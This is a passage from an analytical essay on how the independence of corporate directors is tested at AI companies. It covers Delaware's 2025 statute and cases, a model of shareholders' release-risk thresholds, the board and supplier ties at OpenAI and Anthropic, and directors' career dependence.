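The presumption uses the exchange tests for a purpose they were not designed for. Those tests contain no question about friendship, yet a director who passes them is now harder to challenge over one. A shareholder who learns of a friendship that the board's questionnaire did not cover must still overcome the presumption.

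Legislators made the change because companies had complained that Delaware's rulings were hard to predict, and some large ones were considering leaving (Horvath, Siegel and Wang, 2026, *First Court of Chancery Decision Interpreting New DGCL Amendments Provides Greater Certainty*). A director can also fairly expect to know before a vote whether a court is likely to regard her as compromised.

Senate Bill 21 also created safe harbours, which protect directors from liability for a conflicted deal if fully informed, disinterested directors or shareholders have approved it. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (February 2026), opponents argued that these provisions violated the state's constitution. The Supreme Court considered whether the safe harbours unlawfully took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant fair remedies and whether the law unlawfully abolished claims that had already arisen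 (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026). It unanimously upheld the law on both points. The ruling did not cover the bill's new limits on shareholders' access to company records (Bucilla and Wright, 2026).

Those limits matter because the best evidence of a friendship is often in private messages. Shareholders who meet the bill's conditions can now inspect directors' independence questionnaires, minutes and other formal records. *New Day, New Rules*, by Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, says that to get emails, a shareholder must prove a "compelling need" with clear and convincing evidence. In the Oracle case, many of the Stanford ties came out only after the shareholders got evidence that the committee's report left out.

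### Sports teams and shared boards

The first ruling on the presumption came in June 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Ayers v. Foley*. Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer listed on the NYSE, had granted its founder and chairman, William Foley, $50 million in shares. Patrick Ayers, a shareholder, sued without first asking the board to act, so he had to cast doubt on at least six of the eleven directors. Foley plainly counted as one of the six, and Ayers accepted that five others were independent.

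Three of the remaining directors had served with Foley on the boards of other companies he ran or chaired. Two had collected fees from those boards for up to ten years. All three had invested with Foley in an ice hockey team, and two had also invested with him in European football clubs. Ayers argued that a share in a sports team was a rare and prestigious opportunity.

Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed the challenge to Foley's grant. The complaint did not explain why the fees mattered to people who were already successful, or how Foley could use the investments to influence them. The company's disclosures described the stakes as minority interests, and those in the hockey team as small and non-voting. Will interpreted "substantial" to mean important rather than numerous, so many trivial ties would not add up to a serious one.

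But the claims over the directors' own pay survived against the committee members who had approved it, because people who set their own pay are interested in the result, and the presumption does not cover a deal to which the director is a party.

Will also held that the presumption applies outside the safe harbours, including when a judge decides whether a shareholder may bypass the board. Horvath and colleagues, lawyers at Dechert, welcome this and expect the presumption to extend further. The holding is a trial court's reading of a new statute, and the Delaware Supreme Court could narrow it.

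The ruling leaves the older friendship cases in some doubt. If Zynga's board had found the aeroplane's co-owner independent under Nasdaq's rules, she would now start with the heightened presumption. Ayers's lawyers argued that a sports team was even more exclusive than a shared aeroplane, but the argument failed. A judge might still treat the aeroplane differently, since its owners have to talk to each other and a small investor in a hockey team doesn't have to talk to the other owners. A challenger today should gather facts such as how often two people meet and what each would lose if they fell out.

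Fidelity National moved its legal home to Nevada the day after Ayers sued. Texas is also competing for companies. A 2025 state law lets a listed Texas company ask the state's business court to rule in advance that the members of a board committee are independent and disinterested. Later challengers must produce facts the court has not seen. The procedure covers deals with directors, officers and controlling shareholders, so a board could not use it for an ordinary decision to release a model.

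### A vote to release a model

Suppose the board of a listed Delaware company votes to release a model that two testers consider dangerous, and a shareholder sues. One director who voted for the release owns $20 million of shares and expects it to double their price. She has no material interest in the legal sense, because every other shareholder would gain in proportion. Judges reasoned similarly before 2025. This approach makes sense when a company is negotiating its own sale, because a director's shares give her a strong reason to hold out for a good price, but it misses the most important conflict when the people in danger own no shares. A company that wanted a stricter test could write its own definition of an interest that includes gains common to all shareholders.

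The same definition makes many friendships irrelevant, because under the statute a relationship counts only if the other person has a material interest in the decision. A director's 40-year friendship with the chief executive would not make her conflicted if he would gain from the model's release only as a shareholder, but it could if he had been promised a special bonus for releasing the model by December.

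Delaware's inquiry could still catch some people whom the exchange tests miss. The cloud supplier's engineer might lose her job if the board halted training and the $7 billion contract shrank, a loss the other shareholders would not share. A challenger who showed that her job depended on the contract might overcome the presumption.

If most of the directors have no conflict, the business judgment rule applies. A board that read the testers' warning, questioned them for an afternoon and recorded its reasons would be well protected, even if the testers turned out to be right. The directors would lose that protection if they knew the release was illegal.

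The duty to monitor is more promising, but it mainly concerns boards that don't look for problems. Directors who never asked for safety reports might be in the same position as Blue Bell's, while directors who received the reports and accepted the risk would have a much stronger defence. In the *Citigroup* case of 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that the bank's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to risky mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring misconduct. Much of what an AI company might do with a dangerous model is lawful, so its directors could try the same argument.

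People injured by the model could not sue the directors for breaching their duties to the company, although they might sue the company for negligence. This leaves the enforcement of directors' duties to people who may have profited from the risk. Many corporate lawyers would defend that arrangement and say that protecting the public is a job for regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Independent Directors as a Handy Political Tool* (2013) argues more generally that boards put shareholders first, so they may not stop wrongdoing that benefits shareholders at other people's expense.

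Even when a suit over board oversight succeeds, the money goes to the company. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to monitor aircraft safety, and the Court of Chancery let the main claims proceed in 2021. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

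## Checking shares and business ties

Delaware law does not treat a director as conflicted merely because a release would raise the price of her shares, since every other shareholder gains in proportion. The NYSE likewise does not treat a large shareholding, by itself, as a bar to independence. A director can therefore own many shares, have no ties to the managers and count as independent, yet accept a risk that is far too high for people who own no shares.

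### The release threshold

Suppose a company is worth V. Releasing a new model would raise its value by a fraction g if all goes well, but with probability p it would cause a catastrophe that leaves the shares worthless. The company's expected value after a release is (1 − p)(1 + g)V. Shareholders gain on average if this is more than V, which is true when

p < g / (1 + g)

If the release would add 20% to the company's value, the threshold is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17% (one in six).

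Now suppose that a safe release is worth $1 trillion to society and a catastrophe would cost it $100 trillion. Society gains on average only if (1 − p) × 1 is more than p × 100, so p must be below 1/101, or about 1%. At a risk of 5%, shareholders would gain 14% on average, but society would lose an average of about $4 trillion.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. $100 trillion is less than a year of the world's economic output, so it is far too low for a disaster that killed most people. The gap also depends on how profitable the release is. If it would add only 1% to the company's value, shareholders would accept a risk of only about 1%, so the conflict is worst for the models the company most wants to sell.

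The threshold is the same whether a director holds $20,000 or $20 million of shares, but the larger holding gives her a stronger reason to follow it.

Options are worse than shares. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so its holder gains if the share price rises but loses only the option if it collapses. Suppose a director's options let her buy at today's price and expire soon after a model's planned release. Without the release, the options are worth almost nothing, so she gains on average from releasing the model at nearly any risk short of certain disaster. Options with years left encourage less risk-taking, because they already have some value that a catastrophe would destroy.

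### Would directors and big investors hold back anyway?

A director would suffer in a catastrophe like anyone else. Suppose she owns $20 million of shares and values her own life at $100 million. A successful release earns her $4 million, while a catastrophe that kills her costs her $120 million. Her threshold falls from 17% to 4/124, or about 3%, which is much better but still three times society's threshold.

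But this assumes the catastrophe would certainly kill her. If it killed one person in a hundred at random, her threshold would be 16%, close to its original value. So the objection is strong for human extinction but weak for an engineered disease or a cyberattack that kills a million people and leaves most directors unharmed.

The calculation also leaves out conscience. Many directors would refuse to risk a million strangers' lives, whatever their shares were worth. But an independence rule exists so that nobody has to guess how strong a director's conscience is.

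Another objection concerns large investment funds, which own shares in thousands of companies. Suppose the AI company makes up 1% of a fund's holdings, and a catastrophe would reduce the value of everything else the fund owns by 10%. A successful release would add 0.2% to the fund's value, and a catastrophe would subtract 10.9%. The fund's threshold is therefore about 1.8%, which is not far from society's.

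Directors who voted as a diversified fund would wish might be fairly cautious, but the funds don't make the decision. At Anthropic, the founders can outvote them on general matters, and founders tend to have most of their wealth in one company. Delaware law also doesn't require directors to protect investors' other holdings. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Court of Chancery dismissed a shareholder's claim that Meta's directors should consider the damage its business did to the rest of a diversified investor's portfolio. A fund also counts only losses that reduce the value of its investments, and the deaths of people with little money might hardly affect that value.

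### What happened at the banks

Banks have a milder version of this problem. Their shareholders keep the profits from a risky loan, while creditors and taxpayers may bear much of the loss if the bank fails. *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis* (Erkens, Hung and Matos, 2012) covers 296 financial firms in 30 countries. National economic conditions could not explain why some firms did much worse than others in the same country, so the paper looks for differences in how the firms were governed.

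Firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis, as did firms in which institutions such as investment funds owned more of the shares. Erkens and colleagues attribute the extra risk taken before the crisis to the institutional owners, not the independent directors. Firms with more independent boards did worse because they raised more money by selling new shares during the crisis. That money made creditors more likely to get their loans back but left existing shareholders with a smaller part of a troubled firm, so wealth passed from shareholders to creditors.

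Independent boards may therefore have made the banks safer for outsiders at shareholders' expense, which is what one would want from a board deciding about catastrophic risk. Or they may have given in to regulators, who were pressing banks to raise capital. The study measures shareholders' losses rather than harm to the public, and it compares firms that differed in many ways besides their boards. It gives little reason to think that independent directors cause excessive risk, or that more of them would have prevented it.

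The result for institutional owners fits the argument about diversified funds less well. These investors typically held shares in many companies, yet the financial firms in which they owned larger stakes took more risk. Perhaps they didn't foresee how far the damage would spread, but investors in AI companies could make the same mistake.

### Section 365(c)

At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, directors have to balance shareholders' interests against other people's. Under section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, a director's ownership of the company's stock, or any other interest in it, "shall not alone" create a conflict of interest over a balancing decision. Otherwise, almost any director paid in shares would have a conflict almost all the time. The rule doesn't apply if the interest would create a conflict at an ordinary company, for example if she held a special class of shares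 that a proposed deal would favour over the others.

The words "other interest in the stock" seem broad enough to include options. The word "alone" allows for considering shares together with other facts, such as a bonus that depends on the release date.

The provision matters because section 365(b) protects a director's balancing decision only if it is informed and disinterested. The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a lender to international students. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton, MPower's board approved a deal that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%, after a committee of disinterested directors backed it. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* explains that the court treated section 365(b) as a business judgment rule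 written into the statute. Because of section 365(c), a director with $20 million of Anthropic shares could claim the same protection for a vote to release a model.

That is reasonable at a clothing company deciding how much to spend on organic cotton. Its directors' shares may lead them to spend slightly too little, but the harm is limited. At an AI company, the same provision covers a director whose shares give her a threshold of 17%, compared with the public's 1%.

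Under section 365(c), an unconflicted director's failure to strike the balance also does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on damages and legal costs, unless the charter provides otherwise. An AI company could therefore use its charter to expose its directors to more liability. It could also forbid members of its safety committee to own shares, since section 365(c) does not prevent a company from setting a stricter policy.

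### OpenAI's no-equity rule

OpenAI used to bar all its directors from holding a financial interest in the company. Fortune (2023) reported that this rule was in place when the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. According to *Major Areas of Concern*, a summary of a dossier on OpenAI by two watchdog groups, the company defines independent directors as those without OpenAI equity.

The rule was easy to check, and it removed the most direct way for a director to profit from a release. But it did not cover directors' investments in other companies that benefit from dealing with OpenAI, a gap also criticized in the dossier's summary. A director who owned no OpenAI shares but half of its main chip supplier would have met the rule.

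OpenAI agreed to a different test when it restructured. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the directors of the commercial company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to be independent. Independent directors must not be employees or managers and, "in the determination of the PBC Board", must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This wording can cover outside investments, which the old definition left out, but it does not rule out shares in OpenAI, and it leaves the directors to judge one another's independence.

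OpenAI's *Our structure* names seven independent directors of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, wants OpenAI to publish the independence standard it applies to the commercial company's board and say which directors meet it. This is a modest request, because a listed company must name its independent directors every year.

Even OpenAI directors who own no shares now oversee a charity whose wealth depends on the company's share price. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also has a warrant that gives it more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says this arrangement is meant to give the charity more to spend as the company grows. The directors cannot pocket the money, but some may find it hard to refuse a release that would pay for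 a great deal of medical research. OpenAI requires them to consider only its mission in safety decisions, not shareholders' profits, but a director could sincerely believe that a richer charity serves the mission.

### Who owned the Startup Fund?

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. It marketed the fund as something like a corporate investment arm, but Altman owned it, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. He raised the fund's money from outside investors and made investment decisions. Helen Toner, then a director, later said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, even though he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

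According to Quartz, OpenAI told the news site Axios that this was a "temporary arrangement" and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in it. A March 2024 filing ended Altman's ownership, and Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, took over.

If OpenAI's account is right, Altman controlled the fund but had no claim on its profits. That is better than having both, but control still matters because someone who chooses which start-ups receive money earns their founders' gratitude and has a reason to want the businesses built on OpenAI's models to succeed. A questionnaire covering only shares and income would not reveal this. Altman was also chief executive, so no ordinary test would have counted him as independent, but an outside director could easily have a similar arrangement with another fund.

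### Directors with business on the other side

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed as directors David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY. Both banks are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. Not For Private Gain argues that this may create conflicts of interest. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the appointments, it praised the two men's experience of running global institutions and using technology to widen access to finance, but did not mention that their banks were customers. Vince joined the audit committee, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026). The agreement with California reserves that committee for independent directors, so OpenAI presumably considers Vince independent.

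The company could defend that view. A bank that buys software can usually find another supplier, so it is less dependent than a law firm that lives on one client's fees. The NYSE test doesn't apply to OpenAI, which is not listed yet, but under that test a bank with revenue of $20 billion could pay OpenAI up to $400 million a year without its chief executive failing the test. Running a bank might even make a director more careful, because a model that helps criminals break into accounts would hurt the bank.

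Some other ties are closer. Not For Private Gain lists six of the ten people then on the Foundation's board as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. OpenAI Report Card, another critical review, adds that Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo hold shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. The last column below is an estimate of how a long halt to releases and training might affect each interest.

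| Director | Tie | Likely effect of a long halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in suppliers and partners, including Cerebras and the fusion company Helion | Lower demand for chips and, later, electricity |
| Bret Taylor, chair | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Its products would have to rely on older models or a rival's |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer; owns Cerebras shares | Fewer new models to offer, and lower demand for chips |
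| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | Less need for new data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer | Probably small |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer | Probably small |

Altman is the chief executive, so he is not independent in any case. D'Angelo, Taylor and Ogunlesi matter more here because OpenAI lists all three as independent.

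Altman's investments have drawn the most scrutiny. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies. Its letter, which relies largely on press reports, describes a proposal by Altman that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021, and the deal would have raised its value more than sixfold. After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's board set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, but according to the letter the company did not disclose the details.

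The subject also came up that month at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the charity. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself (stayed out of the decision) where appropriate. Musk's lawyer also challenged Altman's 2023 statement to the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, because Altman had an indirect interest through another company. An advisory jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The trial was about what OpenAI's founders owed the charity, so the verdict is weak evidence about whether the company's directors are independent.

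Recusal works well when OpenAI is negotiating with Helion, because the conflict concerns a single contract. But a halt to training would affect chips, power and data centres, and if every director with an interest in any of them recused themselves, there might be too few left to hold a vote. This makes recusal a poor way to handle conflicts over that decision.

### Suppliers that own shares

Companies that sell computing power to AI developers often also own shares in them. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm after the restructuring. Fortune (2025) reported that, as part of the same deal, OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A halt could therefore reduce both the value of Microsoft's stake and its cloud sales.

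Anthropic has similar ties with more companies. After it went public, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

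Anthropic's main protection is that these new shares, like those Amazon and Google already held, carry no vote on general matters, so the suppliers cannot use them to elect a director. But their contracts give them other rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that, before the listing, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. AMD had promised to buy up to $5 billion of shares as Anthropic received and deployed its chips. It paid half at the listing, and the rest still depends on those milestones.

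Broadcom offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help it rent chips, at 9% interest added to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe about $3.8 billion in interest for the first year, even if the chips sat idle during a halt.

These terms make a halt more expensive for the company, so they give every director a reason to avoid one, even a director with no personal tie to a supplier. Choosing different directors would not change that. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Lenders and investors commonly ask for such terms, and without the money Anthropic might have had far fewer chips to train on.

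Some of Anthropic's directors have business ties too. *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart from May 2026, lists Chris Liddell, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Vas Narasimhan among the directors. Liddell was Microsoft's chief financial officer from 2005 to 2009, but a job that ended so long ago is a weak tie unless he kept his shares. Razavi came from Spark Capital, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic. Partners in venture firms usually receive a share of the profits on their funds' investments, so a partner can gain from a higher share price without owning shares herself. Kreps ran the software company Confluent and Narasimhan ran the drug company Novartis, so anyone assessing them should find out how much business those companies do with Anthropic.

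### Questions for a candidate

An assessor should ask for amounts and dates, because a candidate who says that her holding is "not significant" may be comparing it with a founder's. These questions cover most of the ties above:

- **How much would you gain if the share price doubled, and lose if it fell to zero?** The answer should include her household and any trust or charity she controls, and give each sum as a share of her wealth. A promise to donate the shares helps only partly, since she would probably like the charity to receive more.
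- **Do you have options or warrants, and when do they expire?** An option that expires in March is a reason to want a release in February.
- **When can you sell, and have you borrowed against your shares?** If she has, a fall in the price could force her to repay the loan at once, and she might vote against a halt to avoid that.
- **Do you control any fund, or vote any shares, that you do not own?** This would have uncovered Altman's role in the Startup Fund. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo.
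- **What do your funds own, and do you receive a share of their profits?** A small holding in a fund that tracks the whole market hardly matters. A venture fund with large stakes in chipmakers does, and so does one that owns a rival, which might give her a reason to favour a halt.
- **What does your employer buy from the company, sell to it or lend it?** She may not know, so the assessor should ask the employer's finance department too.
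- **What would a six-month halt cost your employer, your own division and you?** This would identify the cloud supplier's engineer, whose own job may depend on the contract.
- **Would you sell before your first vote?** Moving the shares into a blind trust, where someone else manages them without telling her what they buy or sell, is not enough at first. She knows what she put in, so the conflict remains until she learns that the trustee has sold the shares.

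## Checking career dependence

Career dependence is a director's reliance on the company or its allies for future jobs, board seats, funding or research access. The exchange tests cover jobs and payments from the past three years, but none of the automatic bars covers future ones. If a director agrees in May to become the company's head of research in September, the agreement triggers no automatic bar, and only the board's own finding can stop her from counting as independent in June.

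Most cases are vaguer, because nobody has offered the director anything. Suppose a senior post at the company would earn her an extra $3 million. She guesses that she has a 15% chance of getting it if she supports the chief executive in a dispute over a release, and a 5% chance if she opposes him. Supporting him raises her expected earnings by 10% of $3 million, or $300,000. A consulting fee of that size would disqualify her, but the hope of a job does not, and she may not notice that this hope affects her vote.

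In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the court worried that a director might be influenced by gratitude for his past career. A director's hope for future career benefits is harder to detect because it leaves no record.

### Rewards from controlling shareholders

*Beyond Beholden* (Da Lin, 2019) provides some of the best evidence that such hopes are realistic. It examines 88 deals, announced between 2000 and 2014, in which a controlling shareholder bought out a company's other investors. The controller wants a lower price than the other investors do, so the company asks a committee of independent directors to negotiate. Lin traced the careers of the 222 directors on these committees.

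Forty-five of them (20%) had at some point been a director or senior executive of another company under the same controller. Twenty-five of the 45 took up a new post of this kind after the deal, and only four of those 25 had also held one before it. A check for earlier posts would therefore have missed the other 21.

Ronald Perelman bought out the other shareholders of M&F Worldwide in 2011. Three months after the deal closed, the chairman of the committee that had negotiated with him was invited to join the board of another company in which Perelman held a large stake. The chairman later became president of Perelman's holding company. Another committee member, Viet Dinh, joined the board of Perelman's company Revlon within a year.

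When shareholders sued, Leo Strine ruled that Dinh's new seat would matter only if someone had offered it to him or discussed it with him before the committee approved the deal. Lin objects that no discussion is needed, because directors can see how a controller has treated their predecessors and draw their own conclusions.

The Delaware Court of Chancery considered the same problem among start-ups in *Trados* (2013). The judge acknowledged that directors who cooperate with venture capital firms can expect recommendations for other boards, but held that this general pattern could not prove that a particular director lacked independence. Under the 2025 statute, a material interest includes a potential benefit, so a challenger could argue that a likely job offer counts, but she would still need specific facts about that director.

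Lin's figures do not prove that the later posts were rewards. Every deal in the sample went through, so there is no comparison group of directors who blocked one. Controllers may also rehire people because they know they are competent.

The pattern depended on how many posts a controller had to give. Of the 15 individuals who had controlled several listed companies, 13 had repeat ties with at least one committee member. Among the people and families who had controlled only one company, just one controller had such ties. By that reasoning, Anthropic's seven founders, whose votes fill only three of seven board seats at a single company, have less to offer a director than Perelman did. A venture firm with seats on dozens of boards has much more to offer.

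### Friendly analysts and the chief executive's recruits

Companies can also choose directors who are already sympathetic. *Hiring Cheerleaders* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2012) studied stock analysts who later became independent directors of companies they had covered. Analysts publish advice on whether to buy or sell a company's shares, so their opinions were on record before they joined the board. Their recommendations had been "buy" or "strong buy" 82% of the time, compared with about 57% for other analysts. The recruits had also been less accurate than their peers.

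The analysts may have flattered companies in the hope of a board seat, or the companies may have picked analysts who sincerely admired them. Either way, managers gained a sympathetic director who passed the independence tests. However, the figures cover only what the analysts wrote before they joined, so they don't show how the analysts voted afterwards.

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014), a study of board behaviour, calls a director "co-opted" if she joined after the chief executive took office, on the theory that she may feel loyal to the person who helped choose her. At about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies between 1996 and 2010, co-opted directors held an average of 47% of the seats.

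Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after the company's shares do badly. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-opted directors held about 80% of board seats rather than about 50%. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more. The proportion of formally independent directors explained little about either dismissals or pay.

The study's measures are imprecise. It counts any chief executive who leaves before age 60 as dismissed, and a director who joined after the chief executive may have been someone else's choice. In *Searching For Directors*, Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023) found that companies did not disclose who had recommended 74% of new independent directors. Where companies did disclose this, the chief executive or another executive had recommended 20% of the directors, and search firms 44%.

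The independence rules may even have made co-option more common. After 2002, companies without enough independent directors had to recruit new ones, who joined after the chief executive already in office. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that the number of co-opted directors has risen since then.

The measure is little help at Anthropic, because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began and every outside director joined after him. An assessor there would learn more by asking who first suggested each director.

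### What happens to directors who object

Companies in most countries do not publish how each director voted, but Chinese listed companies have had to since 2004. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) used these records to study 859 proposals that drew dissent between 2004 and 2012.

Companies reappointed 44.6% of the independent directors who dissented, compared with 55.6% of those who did not. Directors seem to have anticipated this. Independent directors in China may serve only two terms at a company, so only those in their first term can hope for reappointment. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely than second-term directors to dissent on the same proposal. This is a good argument for giving safety committee members a single long term.

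Dissent rarely changed the result, since 92% of the proposals passed anyway. But dissenters later gained more board seats at other companies than colleagues who hadn't dissented, and regulators were less likely to punish them if the company had done something wrong.

Jiang and colleagues do not assume that their findings apply in other countries. The Chinese dissenters could earn a reputation because their votes were public. Secrecy is a particular problem at AI companies. A director who loses a private argument over a dangerous model still annoys the managers, but nobody outside the room knows she objected.

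Outsiders may learn very little even from a resignation. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) identified 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024, of which the companies attributed only four to a disagreement. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company reported no disagreement in its filing, although later reports described his frustration with its metaverse plans. An AI company could make dissent more rewarding by promising to publish its directors' votes on safety decisions, perhaps after a year's delay to protect commercial secrets.

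### The market for AI experts

A board that wants a director who can understand a safety report has fairly few candidates, and many of them work for AI companies or may want to. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reported that about 70% of new AI PhD graduates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Those who stay at universities and non-profits often need computing power and money that the companies control. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million for research on controlling very capable AI, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million to university laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers. A grant to a professor's university would not normally trigger either exchange's automatic bars, because the NYSE's limit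 on business payments excludes gifts to tax-exempt organisations and Nasdaq's does not apply to a recipient's ordinary employees.

Access to the models may be harder to replace than money. A researcher who loses one grant can apply for another, but only the developer can let her study the inside of a model it keeps private. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) warned that researchers who tested models for flaws risked losing their accounts. They also argued that the companies' own access programmes were not independent of corporate incentives.

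Former employees sometimes go back. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in August 2024, as part of a deal that licensed the start-up's technology to Google. The automatic bars no longer cover a job three years after it ends. That makes sense for a retired executive, but an engineer who left an AI company three years ago may be planning to return.

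Officials also move into the industry. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Neither move is evidence of favouritism, and a former official may know more about espionage than anyone else on the board. But someone who hopes to build a second career on technology companies' boards has a reason to stay popular with the people who choose directors. In the Chinese study, directors who were government officials were less likely to dissent than any other group except the heads of other companies.

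### The dependence ratio

A rough measure of career dependence is the share of the director's expected income and research funding over the next five years that the company and its allies could grant or withhold. An ally is anyone who might favour or drop her to please the company's managers, such as a founder, a large investor or a foundation that one of them funds. An uncertain benefit counts at its value multiplied by its probability.

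Take a university researcher who joins an AI company's board:

| Source | Expected amount over five years | Could the company or an ally withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| University salary | $800,000 | No |
| Board fees | $500,000 | Yes |
| Grant from a foundation that a founder funds | $400,000 | Yes |
| Free computing time from the company | $100,000 | Yes |
| One-in-ten chance of a job there paying $2 million more than her salary | $200,000 | Yes |

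The company and its allies control $1.2 million of the $2 million, so her ratio is 60%. None of that $1.2 million counts against her under the exchange tests. Since every paid director receives board fees, an assessor might also calculate the ratio without those fees, which gives $700,000 out of $1.5 million, or 47%.

No research supports a particular cut-off. Two honest assessors could also get quite different answers, largely because they may disagree about who counts as an ally. If the researcher's other funders would avoid anyone who had embarrassed a leading AI company, her ratio would be well above 60%. An assessor should therefore calculate the ratio once with a narrow list of allies and once with a broad one, and report both results.

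The ratio also doesn't account for how easily she could replace the lost money. If other funders would make up half of the $1.2 million, she would be risking only $600,000, or 30% of her total. The ratio leaves out savings too. A researcher with $20 million in the bank can afford to lose a grant, although her students may not be able to.

Some of the most valuable benefits are hard to price. Model access might be worth $50,000 in fees but also be the only way for a director to finish a project she has spent six years on. The five-year limit is also arbitrary, and it leaves out a 30-year-old's best chance of a senior job at the company if that chance is ten years away. A low ratio is therefore weak evidence of independence, but a high ratio is a good reason to keep a director off a safety committee unless she finds other funding first.

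### Reputation, wealth and age

The main argument against worrying about career dependence is that a director's career also gives her a reason to be tough. Other companies want directors whom investors trust, and a scandal at one company can damage her standing on other boards. The Delaware Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Beam*, when it doubted that a director would risk her reputation for a friend.

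Evidence from America as well as China supports this view. *The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills* (Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry, 2024) finds that directors who adopted this defence, which makes a hostile takeover extremely expensive, won fewer shareholder votes, lost seats on their other boards more often and were less likely to get new ones. But the research Lin reviews is mixed. For example, outside directors of companies caught backdating share options found new seats about as easily as other directors.

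Even where the penalties work, they mostly punish directors for failing shareholders. Suppose a director persuades the board to cancel a release that had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Investors will see the lost profit, but nobody will know whether she prevented a catastrophe. If she approves the release instead, there is a 98% chance that it causes no catastrophe and her decision looks sensible.

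A reputation for caution may help a director's career more among safety researchers, universities and charitable funders. Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever both voted to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI in November 2023. Toner stayed at a Georgetown University research centre and later became its interim head, while Sutskever had raised $1 billion for a new AI company by September 2024. OpenAI could not easily damage either of their careers. A little-known researcher whose laboratory depends on company grants would take a much bigger risk by voting the same way.

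Another answer is to appoint people who are rich or close to retirement. Their dependence ratio may be close to zero, and a judge is unlikely to think a wealthy director would compromise herself for a few hundred thousand dollars in fees. But rich people still want board seats. Lin describes Paul Gould, who served on the boards of five companies linked to the media investor John Malone. The committee reviewing one deal decided that his director fees were too small, given his personal finances, to affect his independence. If so, he presumably accepted the seats for other reasons, such as status, interesting work or the company of people he liked.

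Age is not reliable protection either. Jiang and colleagues found that a director ten years older than another was about three percentage points less likely to dissent on the same proposal. The difference was concentrated among directors who were already well known. A director near retirement has less to gain from pleasing the managers, but she also has less time to benefit from a reputation for standing up to them.

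For a director with most of her career ahead of her, a company could apply the look-back period in reverse, forbidding members of its safety committee to accept jobs, grants or other board seats from the company or its allies for three years after they leave. That would remove much of the hope of such rewards, but a young researcher would have to give up some of the best jobs in her field, and many would refuse to serve.

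## Checking friendships and shared circles

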